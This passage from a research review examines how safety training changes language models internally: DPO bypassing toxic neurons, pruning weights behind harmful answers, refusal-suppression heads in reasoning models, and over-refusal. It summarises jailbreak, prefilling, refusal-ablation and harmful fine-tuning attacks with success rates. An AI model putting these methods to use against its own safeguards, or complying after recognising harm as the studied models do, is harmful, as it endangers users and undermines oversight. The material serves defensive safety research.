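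The last two columns differ in more than the weighting, because plain DPO started from a different model and used different preference data. Hu and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same data with Llama-3.1-8B, and report that AW-DPO was both safer and more useful. But their evidence that plain DPO harms usefulness is doubtful. They mainly cite a fall in Mistral's general knowledge score from 48.32% to 41.45%, but they report the same 41.45%, with the same spread, for Llama-2 after DPO, which looks like a copying error. With AW-DPO, knowledge scores, which don't measure over-refusal, stayed within about a point of those for SFT with reasoning, except in Llama-3.2-3B, which lost three points.

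Two further results cast doubt on the idea that the models lacked reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning, a strong general reasoner from Microsoft, did much worse on safety than the AW-DPO models, so whatever the AW-DPO models gained was specific to safety. The trained models also still refused well when Hu's group prompted them to skip the written reasoning. The explanations may have taught the models to recognise more kinds of harm without making refusal depend on reasoning through each case.

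### Where refusal begins and how a model judges harm

Qi's work shows that an explanation can be useful to developers even if it doesn't reach the level of circuits. The group looked at output probabilities, without probing or ablating anything inside the model. From these they identified which examples were missing from the training data, and adding them worked. They also correctly predicted that protecting the first few tokens would preserve refusal during fine-tuning. Critics of safety training often contrast treating symptoms with explaining causes, but this work doesn't fit neatly into either category.

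Shallow alignment explains only what happens once an answer has begun. When a disguised request succeeds, the model often chooses the compliant opening itself. Shallow alignment helps explain why the model doesn't stop later, but it doesn't show whether the model missed the harm at the outset or recognised it and complied. Nor does it explain why a model starts refusing a harmless request, only why it finishes the refusal.

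Some evidence suggests that information about harm remains available while a model complies. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and trained probes on the activations there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more easily the probes could tell it from a harmless one. Activations at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that models detect harm mainly when they are about to start a reply, which would fit with refusal being concentrated there. The marker might itself trigger the detection, in which case the model may not have been detecting the harm as it wrote.

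## What DPO and alignment training change in the weights

Qi's group found that once a harmful answer has begun, chat models and their base models assign largely similar probabilities to how it continues. This suggests that the ability to write such answers survives safety training, but we can't tell from output probabilities what happened to the weights behind it. Training might have removed the ability, left it in place but taught the model to bypass it, or changed which weights it depends on.

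If training removes the model's ability to give harmful answers, an attacker has to teach it again. If training only steers around that ability, a small change inside the model could bring it back. If training reorganises it, the model can still give harmful answers, but developers might be able to find and disable the weights those answers depend on.

### Toxic neurons that DPO left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what alignment training changes in the weights of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters. GPT-2 isn't a chatbot and has no refusals to study, so they examined toxic text, such as swearing and insults, instead of answers to harmful queries.

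Their analysis depends on how an MLP block works. The block contains thousands of neurons, each with two lists of numbers, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It reads the model's running state $x$ and adds to it

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $g$ is the activation function. The key determines when a neuron becomes active, and the value determines what the neuron then adds. If a value vector points towards swear words, those words become more likely whenever its neuron is active.

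To find such neurons, Lee's group trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. The group then tested GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Subtracting one of the toxic vectors from the model's final layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

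DPO lowered the score to 0.208. Each training pair consisted of two continuations of a sentence from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation without steering, and the rejected one while the researchers steered it towards toxic text.

Yet DPO barely changed the weights. The cosine similarity between each set of weights before and after training was above 0.99, including for the toxic neurons. These neurons had become less active because the running state that reached them had shifted.

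Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to that shift. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given input, and GPT-2's activation function gives them a slightly negative output. DPO mostly nudged these neurons' value vectors in the direction opposite to the shift, and multiplying by the negative output reversed the sign, so the changes contributed to the shift. For example, with invented numbers, a nudge of −0.01 multiplied by an activation of −0.1 contributes +0.001, and ten thousand such contributions add up to 10.

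Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them. To test this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, and the model's general language quality didn't decline.

This is good evidence that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed it. Suppose a toxic neuron's input $k \cdot x$ was 2 before DPO and 0.2 afterwards. Its activation falls from about 1.95 to 0.12, and multiplying the key by 10 restores it. If DPO had instead pushed the input to −0.2, the same scaling would make it −2, and the neuron would stay almost inactive. Scaling the keys therefore amplifies neurons that are still slightly active. Doing this to toxic neurons would probably make any model more toxic, however DPO works.

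### Why a few toxic neurons aren't enough

Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, who led the GPT-2 study, tested whether DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. In GPT-2 and three larger models, they took the model before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If the explanation were right, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. It achieved only 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

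DPO shifted activations slightly across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the model away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved it towards it. The fall in toxicity was the small difference between these two large, opposing effects.

Yang's group sorted the helpful neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. After DPO, neurons that point towards toxicity were less active and those that point away from it were more active. The group then set the neurons in one category after another to their post-DPO activations. The table gives the share of DPO's toxicity reduction reached at each step, calculated from the published scores.

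| Neurons set to post-DPO values | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Adding anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Adding toxic, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Adding anti-toxic, positive | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Together, the four groups of neurons roughly match or exceed DPO. They can exceed it because the experiment leaves out the neurons that DPO moved the wrong way.

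The differences between rows don't reliably measure each group's contribution, because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the groups. The effects aren't additive. In Mistral, the 256 most toxic neurons produced 16% of the reduction, but the first group, with about 71,000 neurons, produced only 2%.

Every neuron that moved in the helpful direction belongs, by definition, to one of the four groups. In Llama, that is about 240,000 neurons, or just over half. The experiment confirms that the effect is widely spread, but it doesn't identify four parts of the model with separate functions.

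The sorting also assumes that toxicity is a single direction. In a test with three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could count as toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another.

They also imitated DPO without training, by changing the activations of about 55% of neurons by 1% each in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Toxicity was as low as under DPO or lower in all four models, but a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text fell further than it did under DPO. In Llama, it fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 under DPO.

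The two studies disagree about how DPO reduces toxic output, but both found that it left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues infer that small disruptions anywhere in the network could reactivate harmful behaviour. This is plausible because the change is spread so thinly, but they didn't test it.

Both groups suspect that the KL penalty keeps the weight changes small. But the penalty limits changes in the model's outputs, and only indirectly those in its weights. It also may not be the whole explanation, because training methods without it leave most of a model unchanged too.

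### A separate region for unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues compared three safety training methods, two of which lack the penalty, in small models trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each input contained rules for replacing symbols, called tasks, and a string of symbols to apply them to. The combination of tasks and string determined whether an input was unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". To refuse, a model produced a single "null" token. The researchers knew exactly which inputs were unsafe and which ones the model had seen in training, something nobody knows for a commercial chatbot.

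They trained copies with SFT, with DPO and with unlearning, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{preferred answer}) - \gamma\, \ell(\text{unwanted answer}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual SFT loss on an answer, so the second term makes the unwanted answer less likely. Neither SFT nor this form of unlearning includes a KL penalty.

All three methods produced the same pattern. In the later layers, activations for unsafe inputs moved away from those for safe inputs, and the gap was wider after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. In an MLP layer with weights $W$, training added a small change $\Delta W$, so that the layer's output became

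$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a.$$

$\Delta W a$ was close to zero for safe inputs. For unsafe inputs, it was larger and mostly pointed in directions the original weights couldn't produce.

An invented example with two numbers shows how this works. Let $W$ copy the first number of an input and ignore the second, and let $\Delta W$ copy only the second. These are the outputs:

| Input | Before safety training | After safety training |
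|---|---|---|
| Safe (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Unsafe (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Disguised unsafe (3, 0.1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0.1) |

Before training, the layer does not separate the safe, unsafe and disguised inputs, so the model carries out the task for all three. Training moves the unsafe input's representation away from that of the safe one, and later layers can then produce a refusal. The disguised input barely activates this change, so the layer processes it almost like the safe one.

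One family of disguises for unsafe requests succeeded against the DPO-trained model 97.2% of the time, and another succeeded 31.5% of the time. The more successful disguises produced activations closer to those of safe inputs. When a disguise succeeded, the model carried out the unsafe task correctly, so it must have kept the ability, even after training that the researchers call unlearning.

They also scaled the weight change, using $W + \alpha \Delta W$ with different values of $\alpha$. This mainly affected unsafe inputs, as expected from the explanation. Values above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to disguised inputs without harming its performance on safe ones, so SFT had apparently changed the weights in a useful direction, but not by enough.

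The evidence from real models is narrower. Jain's group compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. They found the same separation of activations in the chat models and examined the direction of the weight changes. But Meta gave the chat models instruction training as well as safety training, so the separation may not come from safety training alone. The results also don't show how SFT differs from DPO or unlearning, because no Llama version was trained with only one of these methods.

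Some results from the artificial language may not carry over to real models. As safety training on that language progressed, a single direction came to account for about 62% of the spread in activations for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe ones. This resembles the refusal direction found in chat models, but it may have arisen because every refusal in the artificial language was the same token. Labunets showed that uniform refusals can concentrate refusal in a few directions. The results on disguised unsafe inputs may not carry over either. In the artificial language, the model processed successfully disguised inputs as if they were safe, whereas Zhao's group found that some disguises in real models lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high.

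### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

The studies of toxicity and of the artificial language mostly support the view that training bypasses a harmful ability without removing it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether training also changes how the ability is stored. They searched for weights that harmful answers need and ordinary answers don't, and pruned them (set them to zero).

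Their method scores every weight $w$ by its effect on a harmful answer:

$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is again the SFT loss on the answer, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes the weight by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(w)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. If the derivative were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The researchers considered only weights with negative scores for pruning.

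The team got the harmful answers from the models themselves by removing each model's refusals and giving it requests from AdvBench. They then averaged the scores over 412 answers.

Many of the highest-ranked weights presumably help with any answer, for example by keeping sentences grammatical. The team therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and spared the ones that mattered most for those instructions. They ignored the sign of these scores, since a weight with a strong effect in either direction may be worth keeping. They chose the two cut-offs on separate validation requests, aiming to keep harmful answers rare and trivia accuracy high.

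They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

A classifier from the StrongREJECT benchmark scored answers from 0 to 1, with high scores only for answers that complied and gave specific, relevant information. When the researchers started each answer with harmful text, pruning cut the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.17 to about zero in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by about four percentage points in both models.

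The results held up against most other attacks, but not equally well:

| Average harm score, before → after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Very long prompts full of compliant examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

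Pruning helped Llama much less against long prompts. It gave no protection when the prompt contained 16 compliant examples, where the pruned model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218.

Pruning the weights found for one type of harm also substantially reduced harmful answers of almost every other type. To test this, the team would, for instance, find weights using only malware requests and then test the pruned model on privacy violations, after removing any request that fell into both categories. The weights found for different types of harm overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the weights used for trivia questions.

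So harmful answers on different subjects rely partly on the same weights. All these answers comply with requests that the model would normally refuse, so the shared weights might support that compliance rather than represent harm itself. They also don't seem to account for bad behaviour in general. Training a model on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, and pruning the harmful-answer weights beforehand didn't prevent this.

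### Controls and side effects

Setting weights to zero can damage a model in ways that look like safety, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, they pruned random weights of similar size, the same number in each part of the model, and this had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. In the other, they kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the next group. This reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top group did, and in Llama it also did more damage to instruction following.

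In another control, Orgad and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge. Pruning the weights that mattered most for trivia answers reduced trivia accuracy and harmful answers together, roughly in proportion, so the method does not isolate every ability it is applied to. This was only one comparison, and they don't claim that harmful answering is the only ability that can be isolated.

The pruned models were worst at following instructions, and they also refused too much. The team wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-14B refused only 1.4% of the questions but began apologising in 73.0% of its replies, usually before answering the question.

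Using Alpaca for the ordinary instructions may be partly responsible. Few of its instructions resemble harmful requests, so weights that matter mainly for borderline questions had little protection. Xue's group found a similar gap in safety training that used Alpaca for the harmless examples.

The extra refusals don't explain the whole fall in harmful answers. When the team pruned the models and also removed refusal, harm scores still dropped sharply. The models often wrote broken text on harmful subjects, such as a single repeated letter, while their trivia answers remained coherent.

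One broken reply repeated that "we must not advise against providing this information". That reads like a damaged refusal, so the team may not have removed refusal completely, in which case some of the remaining effect could be refusal in another form.

### Writing harmful answers and recognising harm

Orgad's group also asked the pruned models to identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. At first the models mostly refused to explain, so the researchers supplied the first words of a reply. With this prompting, the models could still explain harm fairly well, with average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for Llama (down from 4.6) and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-14B (down from 5.0).

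The group describes recognition of harm as largely intact, which Llama's results only partly support. The pruned model could still recognise harmful requests, but it labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, compared with 2% before pruning.

Fine-tuning the pruned models on only 30 harmful examples brought back most of the harmful answers. A model could hardly learn so much about malware, violence and fraud from 30 examples, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. However, some retrained models wrote answers that looked like harmful instructions but lacked usable detail. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also raised harm scores, though less than in unpruned models.

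Refusal was easier to locate than harmful answering. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of the total, worked about as well as pruning them throughout the model. Getting a similar result for harmful answering took about half of the layers in Llama, and even half wasn't enough in the two Qwen models. A tiny number of weights can therefore be critical even when they are scattered through the network.

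Orgad and colleagues caution that these weights are necessary but not sufficient for much of the harmful behaviour. Removing them reduces it, but the model collapses if researchers keep only these weights and set all the others to zero.

### What changed between OLMo 3's checkpoints

To test whether training creates this arrangement, the group ran the pruning method on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. They tried many pruning settings on each checkpoint and recorded the largest drop in harm scores among the settings that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. A large drop means that harmful answers depend on weights the model does not otherwise need. The group calls this separability.

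In the middle column, the researchers began each answer with harmful text. In the last column, they also removed refusal.

| Checkpoint | Drop in harm score | Drop with refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base, first stage of pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| After a second stage of pretraining | 54.7% | – |
| After training on long documents | 77.6% | – |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
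| Final | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning appeared effective mostly because it made the model refuse more. With refusal removed, the drop in harmful answers from pruning was only 38.5% after SFT, compared with 94.1% after DPO. Pruning after DPO therefore disabled harmful answers even when the model could not refuse.

DPO did not make the model less capable of harm. With refusal removed but nothing else pruned, the harm score was 0.60 after SFT, 0.64 after DPO and 0.62 at the end of training. The ability was as strong as before, but it depended on weights that were easier to separate from the rest. This is evidence that later training did more than add a surface refusal, and a refusal test would not have revealed the change in the weights.

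The change also didn't make OLMo 3 safer to use. In Latif's audit, the model gave more unsafe answers after DPO, and in the OLMo team's own tests, it refused fewer disguised requests. Researchers can use the greater separability to prune the model, but it doesn't protect an unpruned model.

In the OLMo 3 results, the DPO stage coincided with an internal change that went beyond refusal. This suggests that DPO may do more than change behaviour, although findings such as Lee's might seem to show that it changes only how models behave and not what they believe. There is little evidence either way about belief, because none of these studies measured whether a model came to regard harm as something to avoid. Orgad's tests of recognition come closest, but they compared models before and after pruning, not before and after DPO.

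These numbers also need some caution, because a loss of 10 points is nearly a quarter of OLMo's original trivia accuracy of about 44%. When the loss was limited to 5 points, the drops with refusal removed were 38.5% after SFT, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after the final stage. The jump at the DPO stage is still large, but the final stage no longer looks like an improvement.

Results from other models are mixed. Within the 10-point limit, and when the answer began with harmful text, pruning cut harm scores by 57.2% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 94.9% in its chat version. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Pruning cut its harm score by only 39.7% once refusal was removed, similar to OLMo after SFT, so instruction training alone doesn't seem to be enough.

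Orgad and colleagues say that aligned versions were more separable than base versions in every model family, but the base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly higher on this measure than the chat version (97.2% against 96.3%). They note that the base version already refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers, and suggest that it had seen some safety data in pretraining. That is possible, but OLMo's checkpoint after the second stage of pretraining refused or gave warnings in 45% of its answers and was still hard to prune. However, pruning made Qwen refuse more and OLMo refuse less.

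The cause of the jump at OLMo's DPO stage is also uncertain. Orgad's group describes DPO there as training the model to prefer aligned answers over misaligned ones, but only about a tenth of the prompts in that stage came from safety datasets. In many of the pairs, the preferred answer was simply a large model's and the rejected answer a small model's. The change could come from the safety pairs, from comparing answers of any kind, or from further training in general. The group acknowledges that it can't separate these explanations without controlling the training.

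Pruning the versions of OLMo 3 whose DPO data had no safety prompts would be a good first test of whether safety pairs make harmful answers separable. If harmful answers were just as separable in those versions, the safety pairs couldn't be the cause.

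## Reasoning models that recognise harm and answer anyway

Orgad's pruned models could often explain why a request was harmful but could no longer write a harmful answer to it. By contrast, some reasoning models write that a request is risky and then fulfil it. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to Qwen3-8B for a screenplay dialogue persuading a teenager to start using drugs. The model wrote in its reasoning that the dialogue could be misused even though it was fictional, and then wrote the persuasive lines.

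*Chain of Risk* (2026) describes other kinds of failure. In some examples the model accepted the harmful aim from the start, and in others it reasoned harmlessly but gave a dangerous answer. Written reasoning can also misrepresent what leads to an answer, so a remark about risk doesn't prove that the model was close to refusing. To find out whether it was, researchers have looked at the model's activations.

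### A score that drops just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would refuse. From the activation $h_j$ at token $j$, the probe calculates

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_j + b),$$

which the team calls the refusal score. The training examples were harmful AdvBench requests that the model had refused and ordinary chat requests that it had answered. The probe learned only from last-layer activations at the final token before the answer, after the markers that close the reasoning. It classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

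Yin's group then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the score rose as the model worked on a harmful request, stayed high, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a drop the group calls the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in related models that refused reliably. Safer models showed little or no drop. When the team cut the reasoning short and made a model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. This fits Qwen3's higher rates of unsafe answers with thinking on.

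Two of the models with a cliff, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek gave the large model safety training, but Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that no such training is documented for the small ones.

### The heads behind the drop

The markers that close the reasoning are the same for harmless and harmful requests, but the score drops only for harmful ones. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so Yin's team suspected that some of them cause the drop. They took each head's output at that point, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and gave the resulting vector $\Delta h$ to the probe:

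$$s = w \cdot \Delta h + b.$$

For illustration, suppose $w = (2, -1)$ and a head adds $(-1, 1)$. The head contributes −3, which lowers the probe's estimated odds of refusal by a factor of about 20. This counts only the head's direct contribution, not any influence it has through later layers.

Most heads contributed little, but a small number scattered through the deeper layers strongly lowered the score. The team named these refusal suppression heads. Setting the output of 3% of heads to zero brought attack success below 10%. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B had started at between 19% and 38%, depending on the test.

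The paper is inconsistent about what the 3% is a share of. The abstract says 3% of "these heads", meaning the heads that suppress refusal, and the results section also refers to a share of the heads identified. But the method uses 1%, 3% and 10% as thresholds for deciding which heads count as suppression heads, which suggests a share of all the heads in the model. R1-Llama-8B has 1,024 heads, so 3% of them would be about 31. The paper doesn't give the number of suppression heads, but if there were 100, 3% of them would be only three.

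Removing the heads also raised the refusal score, but this is weak evidence that the heads matter, because the team had chosen them for lowering that score. The fall in harmful answers is stronger evidence, though it would be more convincing alongside results for removing the same number of random heads and for harmless requests. The team tested written answers only with 1% and 3% of heads removed, because removing many can make the text collapse, and a safety classifier would probably label collapsed text safe. They also acknowledge that a head may serve several purposes and that other parts of a model can compensate for its loss.

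### Fine-tuning on the largest drops

Yin and colleagues used the drop in refusal score to choose training data. For each example, they subtracted the final score from the highest score during reasoning, so an example that peaked at 0.9 and ended at 0.2 would get 0.7. They ranked 40,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak's training set by this difference and fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest drops. The alternatives were to use all the data, or to select unsafe cases by keyword or with Llama Guard.

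| Training examples | Number | Attack success, JailbreakBench: R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-7B | Attack success, WildJailbreak: R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keyword | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

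Training on the small set achieved most of the improvement, though full training was safer in every column. The small set also reduced general ability less. R1-Qwen-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.4% to 44.7% with the small set and to 42.9% with full training.

The abstract gives the data needed as 1.7%, which matches 700 out of 40,000 examples. The introduction puts it at 1.3%, or about 520 examples, and reports that attack success fell below 5%, but the table has rates from 3.0% to 6.0%. The abstract's figure for data and the table's attack success rates are therefore safer to rely on.

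Choosing examples by the size of the drop may not be why so few were enough. The paper doesn't compare the 700 examples with 700 chosen at random or by Llama Guard. The largest drops may also just occur on requests that the model currently answers, which a developer could find by reading its answers. The paper doesn't report over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model becoming more likely to refuse any request.

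### Whether the probe reads refusal or harm

Yin's group interprets the plateau as an intention to refuse, which the model then suppresses. But every refused request in the probe's training data was harmful, and every answered one was harmless. The probe could have separated them just as well by detecting only harmful subject matter, and high accuracy on more examples of the same kind doesn't rule this out.

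The low score at the end is a partial answer, because the request is still harmful when the model is about to comply. The probe was trained at this position, so it probably does track refusal there. The ablations also show that the heads found with the probe affect the model's response.

Neither result establishes what the probe was measuring during the plateau. The probe was trained on activations that differ from those in the middle of the reasoning, and harmful subject matter alone might keep its score high. The similar plateau in safer models doesn't rule this out, because they would register the subject matter too. If so, the model recognises the harm but may never have intended to refuse, and the heads would have no such intention to suppress.

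A better test compares harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, so that harm alone can't separate them. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used one probe to make this comparison in Qwen3-4B and a second to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. With thinking on, the second probe separated harmful from harmless requests throughout the reasoning, but the first probe's scores for refused and answered requests overlapped during the reasoning. With thinking off, refused and answered requests became separable around the empty space where the reasoning would have been.

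This result supports the view that the model recognised harm without having settled on refusal. But it comes from one small model, and Yan's group averaged the scores over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a brief signal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found a similar pattern in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. A probe could detect harmfulness during the reasoning, but MLP blocks added a strong refusal signal only at the start of the answer. Yin's group studied attention heads and left MLP blocks largely unexplored.

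The evidence that recognition and refusal are separate is stronger in ordinary chat models. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama-2-Chat. The harm direction also varied with the type of risk, while the refusal direction stayed much the same. Recognition and refusal are still connected, because adding the harm direction made Llama-3-Instruct refuse up to 94% of harmless requests. Adding it had much less effect in Llama-2-Chat and Qwen2-Instruct, so how readily recognition leads to refusal seems to depend on the model.

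### When the outcome is settled

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied the text that models write. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five pieces of reasoning for each prompt, and sampled five answers after each piece. A judge scored compliance from 0 to 1.

If one piece of reasoning always leads to refusal and another always leads to compliance, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall but 0 when the reasoning is held constant. Holding the reasoning constant substantially reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, although it refused so often that its scores varied little to begin with.

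For each of two models, the team picked the 32 prompts on which the reasoning made the most difference. To see when the outcome became fixed, they restarted the reasoning after successive sentences and generated ten continuations each time. In R1-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome took shape gradually.

Small differences in that sentence could greatly change compliance. For one harmful request, the average compliance score was 0.98 with an opening that treated the question as the model's own to work out, and 0.00 with one that attributed the question to someone else. The pattern didn't always hold, since another opening of the first kind scored 0.18. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-Qwen-7B, perhaps because both models had been trained to imitate the same teacher model.

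These results make it harder to interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse. If the first sentence of the reasoning makes compliance nearly certain, a high refusal score after it can't reflect the decision, and the heads that Yin's group found might be carrying out an earlier decision. This is only an inference, because Yamaguchi's team chose prompts whose outcome varied, and neither group measured both the refusal score and the point of decision on the same reasoning.

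*First Token Matters* (2026) places the loss of refusal even earlier. It compared the R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families and found that refusal strength dropped sharply at the first generated token, before any real reasoning. A reasoning model could lose some of the refusal signal at the start and more at the end. But an early loss is hard to reconcile with a plateau as high as in safer models, unless Yin's probe was detecting harm rather than refusal at that stage.

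The refusal direction still had an effect in these models. Steering R1-Llama-8B towards refusal cut attack success on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and steering it away from refusal raised the rate to 75%. (Yin's group reported a starting rate of 32.0% for the same model and benchmark.) Yamaguchi's team found that ablating the direction made all four of their models comply more, but less reliably than in chat models. Ablation also typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to isolate in reasoning models.

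### What the refusal decision draws on

A model may recognise more about what is wrong than it uses when deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared OLMo 3's activations on moral and neutral texts and found a three-dimensional "moral subspace" that had formed during pretraining. SFT rotated this subspace by about 40 degrees, and DPO did not rotate it further. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, so it formed mostly in later training.

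This gives a little evidence about whether DPO changes more than behaviour. In OLMo 3, DPO left this representation of moral content in place, though representing moral content isn't the same as regarding harm as something to avoid.

To test what refusal depends on, the study used 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. It copied part of the activations from one request in each pair to the other and measured the effect as a fraction of the effect of a full copy.

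| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral content kept changing the judgment signal, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend more on a narrow harm signal than on a broad moral assessment. Such a model could represent a request as wrong in many respects and still not refuse it if the harm signal was weak.

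The evidence for this is weak because, with only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. OLMo 3 also refused at most about 17% of the harmful requests in a related test, which left little refusal behaviour to study. Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result, with 85% for refusal and 79% for judgment, which suggests that its refusals do draw on broad moral content. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

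In a small test on GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that argued for or against helping. The model refused all seven harmless requests when the inserted text called them harmful, and complied with six of ten harmful requests when the text justified them. This fits Yamaguchi's finding that the outcome develops gradually in that model.

### A guideline the model writes for itself

Wang's group tried to get Qwen3 models to act on the risks they could recognise. Each model saw a few harmful and harmless prompts and wrote a guideline for telling them apart. It tested the guideline on further prompts, revised it four times using its mistakes, and kept the version it gave the highest score.

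With the guideline in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate on WildJailbreak fell from 51.4% to 4.3%, while over-refusal rose only from 3.3% to 3.8%. The weights hadn't changed, so the model could already tell most harmful requests from harmless ones and refuse the harmful ones when told what to look for. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, wrote a less useful guideline, which reduced its unsafe rate from 55.2% to 37.6%. A prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies reduced it to 23.8%.

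The team then trained the two larger models to behave this way without the guideline. For SFT, each model learned to imitate its own answers to 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, which it had written with the guideline. The team then applied DPO, using 240 pairs that contrasted a correct response with one of the SFT model's remaining mistakes. The last two columns give attack success for two automated searches that adapted to each model. One search varied the framing of a request, and the other added text to it.

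| Model | Training | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak | Adaptive framing | Adaptive added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.4% | 3.3% | 76% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 10.0% | 16.7% | 51% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, then DPO | 12.4% | 15.7% | 46% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 47.6% | 3.8% | 54% | 82% |
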